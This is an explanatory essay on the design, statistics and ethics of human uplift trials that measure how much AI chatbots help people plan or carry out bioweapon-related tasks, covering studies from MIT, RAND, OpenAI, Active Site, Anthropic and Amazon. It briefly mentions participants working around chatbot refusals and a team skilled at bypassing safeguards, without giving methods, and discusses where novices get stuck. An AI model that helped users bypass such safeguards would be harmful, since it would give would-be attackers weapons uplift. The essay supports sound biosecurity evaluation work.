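# The ethics and safety of AI bioweapon-uplift trials with human participants

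## What an uplift trial is, and how the first three were run

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI system helps people do a task. Researchers randomly assign half the participants to use an AI system and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. They then give everyone the same task and compare the results. In biosecurity, the task relates to biological weapons. Participants may write a plan for an imaginary attack, answer questions about one stage of making a weapon, or practise laboratory techniques on harmless organisms. AI companies and research institutes have run such trials since 2023, mainly to judge which safeguards a model needs. The trials are controversial because participants and people who read the results may learn some of what the researchers are testing.

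Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the internet alone. Suppose judges give home cooks who use a chatbot an average of 7 out of 10 for a soufflé, and give cooks who have only a search engine a 5. The uplift is 2 points. The cooks with only the search engine are the control group, the participants who work without the AI system. Without a control group of similar cooks, nobody could tell how much the chatbot helped, because the cooks who scored 7 might have done as well without it.

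In a planning trial, participants only write answers or plans. In a laboratory trial, they do hands-on biology with harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms, and judges assess the results. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) described early hands-on work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where people asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for help with standard tasks such as maintaining cells in culture. The three earliest studies of weapons-related uplift were all planning trials.

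An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. A neighbourhood newsletter that accurately lists the houses with broken alarms, for example, could help burglars.

### The argument for running trials

The case for these trials comes down to four premises:

1. Decisions about releasing a model, and about its safeguards, depend on whether the model makes people more able to do harm.
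2. Only trials with people can show whether it does.
3. The danger that a trial adds is small, and researchers can contain it.
4. Someone independent checks that this is so.

Almost everyone agrees that release decisions should depend on the harm a model makes possible. People disagree about whether testing for that harm requires human participants, how much danger the tests add, and who should check them. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gives the usual reason for including people (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). A user tailors the questions, notices mistakes and follows up, so a person working with a model may get further than the model's own test scores suggest. If benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions given to the AI system with no human user, were enough, no participant would have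 to learn anything dangerous. For independent review, researchers commonly rely on an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve a study and whose job is to protect its participants rather than the wider public.

### The MIT classroom exercise

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the first of the three studies, a one-hour class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in a course called Safeguarding the Future. Non-scientist students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate-level training in the sciences sat out. The students had no relevant technical background, although they had heard experts lecture on biological risk and knew what a deliberate pandemic was. Each group shared one computer with a range of chatbots, including GPT-4,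 and could use search engines on their own devices. Their task was to find out how far the chatbots would help a non-expert towards causing a pandemic.

After an hour, the groups had a list of four candidate viruses and an outline of how someone might obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-capable viruses widely accessible as soon as researchers credibly identified any, even to people with little or no laboratory training. They called for outside experts to evaluate models before release, for developers to remove the most dangerous papers from training data, and for universal screening of DNA orders. They acknowledged that the chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic. They also described the work as a qualitative exercise that lacked the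 replicate prompts and detailed records of a proper experiment.

The result spread much more widely than the caveats. MIT News listed coverage in *Science*, Axios and Vox, and the news service Science|Business reported that two US senators had cited the exercise when they asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate AI and biological weapons.

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023), in *Propaganda or Science*, criticized this exercise for having no internet-only group. 1a3orn traced the evidence behind a prominent policy paper on open-source AI and found that much of it led back to this one hour. After a few searches, 1a3orn also believed that most of the alarming material was easy to find online. Whether or not that is right, the exercise could not measure uplift without a control group, because nobody can say what three similar groups with a search engine would have handed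 in.

The same laboratory responded with a follow-up, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access ...* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include Soice and the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt. It again had no internet-only group. The researchers argued that they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere, but that models help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that people behave differently when something is easier. 1a3orn replied that the same could be said of search engines compared with printed journals, and that if the claim was really about future models, the experiment contributed nothing to it. In the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*, one of the follow-up's authors accepted some of the criticism. An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation to which Soice and Esvelt both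 belonged, agreed that neither paper showed an added risk from current models, but said that people in this field often hold evidence they think too dangerous to share.

That last point explains why outsiders find the field's reasoning hard to follow, but it doesn't excuse the lack of a control group. Researchers can test a claim about ease by giving both groups an hour and counting the results in each.

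Another objection is to publishing the paper at all, and the best version of it comes from Esvelt's own earlier work. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) argued that when scientists published a method for synthesising a virus, press coverage that spelled out the implications spread the hazard efficiently. A paper announcing that chatbots can guide amateurs towards pandemic viruses invites such coverage, and this one received it. Soice and colleagues had anticipated the worry. They judged the risk tolerable because, of the viruses they discussed, those within a non-expert's reach were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if released deliberately, and because they thought the vulnerability was serious enough that policymakers had to know about it. This defence is reasonable for the viruses but weaker for the general gaps in existing controls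 that the paper also described, since those gaps do not depend on the choice of virus.

### RAND's planning trial

In January 2024, RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published a study that included the missing control group. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, had 45 researchers play malicious groups planning an attack, in 15 teams of three. The main comparison used 12 of these teams. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two had the internet plus one of two chatbots. Mouton and colleagues assigned these 12 teams at random. The other three teams, which had unusual mixes of skills, all received a chatbot and worked on the same scenario, so their results are little help in measuring uplift.

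Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could spend at most 80 hours on it. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans for feasibility on a 9-point scale, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and scored them again. The researchers then combined the biological and operational scores into a single "viability" score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This gives more weight to the lower score than an ordinary average does, because excellent logistics can't make up for hopeless biology. Scores of 5 and 1 give a viability of 2.2, where an ordinary average would give 3.

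Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The p-value for this 0.22-point gap was 0.64, which means that if the chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 times in 100. No plan reached the "satisfactory" band, which began at 7. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of the models available in summer 2023.

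The study was too small to rule out a fair-sized benefit from the chatbots. With 12 teams, it could detect a change of about 1 point, as Mouton and colleagues acknowledged, and they estimated that detecting a change of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. (The usual rule, that precision grows with the square root of the sample size, gives a figure nearer twenty.) The published statistics imply that any true effect between roughly −1.2 and +0.8 points would fit the data. Scores for the four internet-only teams alone ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, a spread six times the average difference being studied. A team's members apparently mattered more than its software. One of the extra teams, made up of people skilled at getting round chatbot safeguards, earned the highest score of all 15, and Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score to diligent reading of scientific papers. However,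 only some of the experts scored that plan, and it was left out of the two-day meeting, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

The chat logs support the conclusion better than the p-value does, because the researchers found nothing in them that they thought gave the chatbot teams a real advantage. Participants' impressions were a poor guide, since one team was pleased with its chatbot but received the lowest score of the 12. But RAND tested the models with their safeguards on, and one of the two refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. The trial could not show what the same models would have added without safeguards.

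In a 2024 newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, RAND said that existing models could produce troubling content but could not help to bring about an attack. Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought similar wording in RAND's press release was an overstatement, because the teams had only produced plans. The finding is also dated. RAND later published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued that newer models could already guide a motivated user.

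RAND took more care over information hazards than the MIT group had. The teams worked on a protected network and reached the chatbots only through a custom interface. The project used no classified material, and the published report contains scores and summaries but no attack plans. Mouton and colleagues printed excerpts from chats, including some about dangerous organisms, on the ground that similar information was already online, but they edited the prompts to hide how the teams had got past refusals. They also withheld the chatbots' names, calling them only "LLM A" and "LLM B". They said this was fairer to the models, since a few striking examples might give a false impression of any one of them. Walsh objected that without the names nobody could compare the result with later ones or tell which kinds of model it applied to.

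### OpenAI's trial

OpenAI published a much larger study on January 31, 2024, within days of RAND's. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. In each cohort, 25 people chosen at random had only the internet, and the other 25 also had GPT-4. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, each matching a stage of making a biological weapon. Graders who did not know whether a participant had used the model scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation.

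The student cohort had the standard GPT-4, while the expert cohort had a safeguards-off model, a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. OpenAI gave the experts this version because it wanted to see the full range of what its model could do, and because few of them used chatbots much and so were unlikely to know how to get answers from a model that refused. OpenAI kept this version from the students because it was sensitive. The experts who used it worked at a secure site, under supervision and without their phones.

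All 100 participants were US citizens or permanent residents, passed a criminal background check, signed a confidentiality agreement and received training in the risks of dual-use research, which is research meant to do good whose results could also be used to cause harm. Each task concerned a different organism and process, so that nobody could combine the five answers to make one weapon. OpenAI released only a sample of the tasks and grading rubrics. Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks, ran the training, supplied the expert grading, and handled consent through its own IRB. Holding all these roles may have made it harder for the firm to review the trial independently.

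With GPT-4, mean accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

The gap between 0.88 and 0.25 does not show that AI helps experts more than beginners, because the experts both knew more biology and had a model that rarely refused, and the trial did not separate these two effects. Refusals appeared in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', and some students spent a good part of their session trying to get around them. However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) later reported large gains for novices on computer-based tasks.

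### The dispute over OpenAI's statistics

Most of the argument about the OpenAI trial concerned a footnote about statistical significance. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, a threshold of 0.05. If they run 50 independent tests at that threshold and there is no real effect, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 92%. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI compared its groups on five measures, for five tasks, in two cohorts, which could make as many as 50 tests, but it did not publish the number it divided by. The threshold was 0.001 if OpenAI counted all 50 tests, or 0.005 if it counted only the ten accuracy comparisons.

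The protection reduces statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With two groups of 25 and a true effect of 0.7 standard deviations, which most researchers would call substantial, a one-sided test like OpenAI's has about an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 0.05 threshold. At 0.001, the chance falls to roughly 25%. OpenAI conceded in the footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

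Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, thought the Bonferroni correction was the wrong tool. He argued that it is meant for studies in which a researcher tries many comparisons with no particular hypothesis and reports whichever one looks significant. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious hypothesis from the start, that access to GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and needed only one test to answer it. He pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which is as unlikely as five fair coins all landing heads, or 1 in 32. On one of the tasks, four of 25 experts with the model reached the score that OpenAI treated as concerning, compared with one of 25 without it. He added that a null result from groups this small could never show that the model was harmless.

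The main complaint is sound. Because the tests overlapped so heavily, a correction that treats them as 50 separate chances for error was stricter than necessary. The coin comparison is weaker because it assumes five independent tosses, when the same people did all five tasks. If the AI group happened to contain a few better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task. The four-to-one split among high scorers is also weak evidence, since at least four of the five would land in the AI group about 17% of the time even if the model made no difference.

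OpenAI had some reason to correct for multiple comparisons. It reported results for each task and measure, and readers would have seized on the highest bar in the chart, so a correction is proper for claims about individual results. It also listed five outcome measures without naming a primary one, and choosing total accuracy after seeing the data would have been a minor case of picking a measure to fit the results. The correction seems suited to judging which task GPT-4 helped with, but not to judging whether it helped. On whether it helped, OpenAI's own footnote supports Marcus, who asked for a larger trial with a single test fixed in advance.

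The choice of threshold matters more here than in most research because missing a real effect can do more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm leads a company to delay a release or add unnecessary safeguards, and a further trial can correct the mistake. A missed effect may lead it to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and the company cannot take the model back if it has let people download it. OpenAI acknowledged that ordinary statistical practice is designed to limit false positives, and that a false negative may be far more harmful in a test meant to give early warning. It still reported its headline result by the ordinary standard.

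A looser threshold would catch more real effects but also produce more false alarms. More participants would reduce both kinds of error, but OpenAI had kept the number down partly on purpose, because each trial exposes another group of people to information about biological weapons, and other developers would be running their own trials. RAND's tenfold increase would mean 120 teams and 360 people.

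## Whether the risk can be measured without human participants

The second premise of the case for trials is that benchmarks cannot replace human participants. By early 2025, models' scores on biology benchmarks looked alarming. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, a METR researcher and Active Site, a laboratory research group in Massachusetts, gave models of that generation to novices to see how much of this ability carried over to laboratory work.

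### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and the stock list they ordered from included items they did not need. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group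 had produced them.

Hong and colleagues had registered completion of the three core tasks in advance as their main outcome. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed all three. But the AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. On one of these, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the control group, where 55.3% succeeded. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

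Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true figure if the model is right, ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, more than double the success rate. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. They added this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less trust than the registered one, though it uses much more of the data.

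The registered result is weak evidence that AI did not help. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, while outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Only nine of the 153 participants did, which left very little to compare. Doubling the control group's odds of success (the number who succeed divided by the number who fail) would have raised its completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which is roughly the effect the planners had assumed. The result therefore counts against uplift as large as they expected, but hardly at all against a doubling of the odds.

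The trial produced evidence that no benchmark could have. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show a chatbot. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that the models would have helped.

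### Bad advice and old models

One explanation for the low completion rates is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and struggle to put into words. If that is the obstacle, better chatbots may not remove it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another explanation, based on a review of the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks by researchers from SecureBio and RAND. They examined one step of a core task, choosing the right materials, which can be done entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered any materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench.

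But many of the 56 had ordered several options, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more paired the right materials with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

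The 41% is an upper limit, because people who choose materials well may also be better with their hands, and the others might have failed in the laboratory even with good advice. Only another trial could confirm that better advice leads to better laboratory work. But after the reanalysis, there is much less reason to treat Active Site's result as proof that the need for hands-on skill will remain a barrier to novices.

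It also shows how quickly a trial's results become outdated. Participants finished in August 2025, the paper appeared in February 2026, and the reanalysis followed in November, when the models were more than a year old. The models changed even during the trial, as participants gained access to GPT-5 partway through and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. METR pointed out that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, whereas this trial took a team of four more than a year. Money was less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million and two leading biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But a company can rerun a benchmark on its next model without recruiting new participants, as a trial would require.

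Practitioners in other fields have the same trouble. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies on biology, cybersecurity, education and other subjects. One, who worked on cybersecurity, had seen a model start refusing more requests while keeping the same name. Another said that control participants in a drug trial cannot easily get the drug, but anyone can open a chatbot. A third thought that a beginner who failed with AI today might succeed after six months of practice. Interviewees also warned that a study has to pick one route to a weapon, and that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. Paskov and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Active Site trial, concluded that no single uplift study can settle whether a system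 is safe.

### What a benchmark can rule out

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a second study from February 2026, seems at first to contradict Active Site. Its novices spent up to 13 hours on a problem, all at a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between AI access and the internet alone. Another 47, with scientific and programming backgrounds, worked on longer tasks, each in only one of those conditions. With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%. This is a large effect, somewhat more than threefold, but smaller than the headline finding that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, because that figure is a ratio of odds.

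The same researchers also put the questions directly to the models, and on most of the tests the best model scored higher than the novices who had models to help them. On one test of molecular biology, a model alone scored 49% and assisted novices scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. The novices mostly got less out of the models than the models' own test scores would suggest, whereas OpenAI had included people in its trial because they might get more.

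Where that pattern holds, a benchmark score is an upper bound on what a novice could achieve with the model on the same task, so a low score rules out large uplift without a trial. As METR noted, companies relied on this reasoning for some time because their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Models now beat the experts, so the bound is too high to rule out large uplift. The score also doesn't show how far below the bound real users perform, and Active Site's participants performed far below it.

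The bound did not hold on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found some of the questions online, so this exception may not appear in a test without that problem. A more serious problem is that benchmarks don't measure hands-on work, the ability to recognise a wrong answer, or the persistence to connect many steps over several weeks. Even purely computational benchmarks can mislead. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a published report on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic said it would retire an automated test of DNA design because it doubted that a high score meant the designs would work biologically.

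Even without human participants, benchmarks can therefore support a decision to be careful. But showing that a high-scoring model is harmless in a novice's hands requires observing novices as they use it, because benchmarks can no longer show this.

### Anthropic's trials and thresholds

Anthropic has tied uplift trials to its release decisions more openly than most companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven developers in *Human uplift trials* (2025) and listed a trial only for Anthropic. It left out OpenAI's trial from the year before. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

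For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic reported that the AI group scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. This ratio is hard to interpret without the two groups' scores. A gain of 15 points out of 100 is a ratio of 2.5 if the control group scored 10, but only about 1.4 if it scored 40. The groups were also very small. With ten people in each, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is very large, about 1.2 standard deviations.

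Anthropic nevertheless acted on the result by releasing Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections that included measures against helping with weapons. It called this a precaution, taken because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would uplift people with a basic scientific education. This is a sensible way to use a small trial, because it treats uncertainty as a reason for safeguards and does not require proof that the model is dangerous.

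The later trials tended to use trained participants and harder tasks. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran a virology trial aimed at the next safety level, ASL-4, and reported that biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with the model as without it. For Opus 4.6, it ran two trials, one on a virology protocol and one on what it called creative biology. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such reports, agreed with the decision to release that model but warned in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process for making such decisions "is breaking down".

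The next virology trial accompanied Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An online summary of that model's system card, *Section 2*, gives mean scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview in an agentic set-up, where the model carries out steps by itself. Participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, against 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. The improvement is large, but a plan with four critical errors would presumably still fail.

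Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It said something similar about Fable 5, the general-use version of the same model, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

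Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, but with a different kind of human evidence. It asked experts to try to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise, biologists paired with AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant-disease specialists, and seven of the nine participants said they could not have done the work without the model.

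Anthropic described no internet-only control group for either exercise. Without one, the findings about uplift are opinions, and opinions had already proved a poor guide in RAND's trial. The exercises do show where the model fails. Users who knew how to challenge its advice tended to catch its errors, while others kept them in their work.

The newest evidence has the same limits. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. In two planning scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 participants in one and 14 in the other said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for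 feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what number would have changed it, and doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

This criticism is fair, because a company that does not name a failing score beforehand can describe each new result as a modest improvement on the last and never declare a failure. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried about this kind of gradual drift, and also complained that readers of a system card often cannot tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned an operation.

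### When a trial is worth running

Hong and colleagues regard trials as essential because laboratory results and benchmark scores diverged so widely. METR, taking a more qualified view, proposed large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with benchmarks filling the gaps between them. A company could tighten its safeguards if a trial showed that a model was too risky. METR acknowledged that the plan depends on releases being reversible, so it does not suit downloadable models.

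However, a company that intends to apply strict safeguards anyway has little to learn from a trial. Anthropic's current practice comes close to this position. It treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1 without claiming to be sure that they have, and says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. METR also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. But filters that block dangerous biology also block some ordinary research, and companies will probably never remove them if they rely on benchmarks alone. A developer that wants to loosen these filters, or to release a high-scoring model without them, has to show that people cannot do much harm with the model. The second premise is true of that decision, but not of the decision to add safeguards.

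It is also unclear whether novices are the right people to study. People with a few years of training know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so a dangerous improvement in a model should show up first among them. By the time novices can complete the work, trained users may have been able to do so for a year or more. The main argument for studying novices is that they vastly outnumber biologists, so even a small uplift could matter if it reached all of them.

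Trials with trained people are also harder to run, because such people are scarce and expensive, and their skills vary so much that two small groups may differ before either uses AI. Researchers can reduce the effect of these differences by having each person do one task with AI and a similar task without it, as the ten non-scientists did in the computer-based study. METR urged researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but warned that such work would need closer oversight. A trained biologist who learns something dangerous in a trial may already have nearly all the skills needed to use it, while a novice still lacks most of them.

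## What participants and readers could learn from a trial

The third premise of the case for trials is that a trial adds little danger and that researchers can contain it. A trial could add danger in three ways. A participant could gain knowledge or skill that would help in an attack. Someone could leak or steal the plans and chat logs. Readers could learn from the published paper which model helps, what it helps with, and where attempts usually fail.

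In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished data, idea and attention hazards. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a capable person needs. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent possibility, even one already in print, because an attacker has many options and no easy way to rank them. In a trial, leaked plans are mainly a data hazard, while publication is mainly an attention hazard. Participants may encounter all three, and may also gain practical skill, which doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

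### What a trial adds

The danger of the information in a trial depends on how much it adds to what the same person could have learned at home. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar test in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, under which information is high-risk only if it gives people significantly more capacity for harm than what is already widely available. Applied to a trial, this test measures the uplift from taking part, compared with what the same person could learn using a search engine and a public chatbot.

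Many participants would learn almost nothing from a trial that they couldn't learn outside it. The control group in a planning trial spends some hours searching the web, and people who use a released model with its safeguards on get the same answers as any customer. Those answers may already reveal a lot. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how to solve ai biosecurity*, quotes an April 2026 *New York Times* investigation for which scientists shared transcripts of well-known chatbots answering questions about biological weapons. An expert considered some of the answers too dangerous to publish.

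A model with its safeguards off can give participants help that the public can't get, so OpenAI had good reason to supervise the experts who used one. How much such a model adds to what people can already find depends on when the trial takes place. If the model is well ahead of anything people can download, its answers are hard to find elsewhere, but a year later they may be easy to get.

Participants probably gain less from hands-on practice than it seems. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, SecureBio, October 2026) estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. The article aims to show that inexperience is a weak defence against attackers. For trials, the estimate is partly reassuring, because any biology course teaches the same basic techniques. But if the article is right that the simplest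 route to misuse needs only foundational skills, a trial that teaches them also teaches something an attacker would need. The control group gets this practice too, along with equipment, materials and an innocent reason for using them.

Expert feedback is much scarcer. Jia and colleagues thought that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years, often with a mentor. Lewis and colleagues argued that the most hazardous piece of information a project needs is the one that is hardest to discover, and that this may be tacit knowledge. A specialist who reads a participant's plan and explains which step would fail may be supplying that knowledge. Researchers can avoid this by withholding grades from participants and asking graders for scores instead of corrections.

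### How many participants might mean harm

A participant's new knowledge endangers the public only if the participant, or someone they tell, wants to misuse it. Nobody knows how common such people are, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would misuse what they learned. The expected number of such people would be 0.015 in a trial of 150 participants and 0.05 in a trial of 500. The larger trial would have about a one in 20 chance of including at least one. Twenty trials of that size would include one on average.

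At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million users would have 10,000 ill-intentioned ones. A trial that leads to better safeguards could therefore easily prevent more harm than it causes. However, the chatbot's users get a model with safeguards, while trial participants may get one without them. Recruits may also differ from the general public. If advertisements for a study of biological weapons attracted ill-intentioned people at ten times the assumed rate, the trial of 500 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one.

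Screening can lower these figures. Background checks exclude some people with criminal records, and identity checks and supervision probably deter others. But none of these measures identifies someone with a clean record who has told nobody about their intentions, or someone who turns to violence two years later.

A test for intent would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose 2,000 people apply, one in 10,000 applicants is ill-intentioned, and the test catches 90% of the ill-intentioned but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, the test would catch 0.18 of the 0.2 ill-intentioned applicants expected and turn away about 100 people who meant no harm. Researchers have far more control over how many people take part and what each of them learns than over what any of them intends.

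### Active Site's precautions

Active Site relied mostly on limiting what participants could learn and handle. Hong and colleagues advertised for participants at universities, on social media and at community events. Participants had to be adult novices with enough English to follow the safety protocols. The researchers excluded anyone who could not complete biosafety training or refused to follow the rules. None of the listed criteria concerned a person's background or intentions.

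Participants gave written consent, received hourly pay, and could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent. Active Site reports that an IRB and a biosafety committee approved the protocol and that safety officers watched the sessions. The stand-in materials were harmless, and those for different tasks did not fit together, so nobody worked on one product from start to finish. Software recorded what people did on the study's laptops, and the rules forbade studying the tasks at home.

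The stand-ins protect people from a laboratory accident, but participants still keep what they learn. They had up to 156 hours at the bench, and some left with skills they did not have in June. The AI group, whose models lacked safety classifiers, could also have asked about something other than the assigned tasks, and the logs would have shown this only afterwards. Still, the techniques were basic, the materials were harmless and staff gave no technical instruction, so the trial probably added little to what a determined person could have learned elsewhere over a summer.

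An advisory board of ten people with expertise in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two members represented funders: Sentinel Bio, which pays for biosecurity work, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies whose models Active Site tested. Hong and colleagues stated that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, but did not say whether the two representatives took part in the decision to publish. A finding of little uplift suits AI companies better than a finding of a lot, so it would have been better to leave that decision to the other eight members.

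The decision itself was reasonable. Readers do learn from the paper where beginners get stuck, which was not common knowledge. The planners had assumed 58.5% of the control group would succeed at one of the core tasks, but only 18% did. An attacker could use that information to decide where to concentrate effort or look for help, which makes it an attention hazard. But knowing that a stage is hard does not make it easier, and people who design safeguards can use the same information to decide which stage to protect.

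### Amazon's attack plans

Amazon ran a far more explicit trial and published it in July 2026. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 527 people who planned mass-casualty attacks or, in the nuclear scenario, the theft and smuggling of weapons material. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) About 139 of them worked on biology. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on a second day. Another group never had the model, and a third had it from the start.

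The researchers recruited participants through professors, university mailing lists and social media. They invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. Those assigned to biology had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The researchers surveyed registrants about their citizenship, age, military and organisational affiliations, coursework and experience with chatbots. Staff then checked each registrant by hand, but the stated purpose was to confirm eligibility and match people to a type of weapon.

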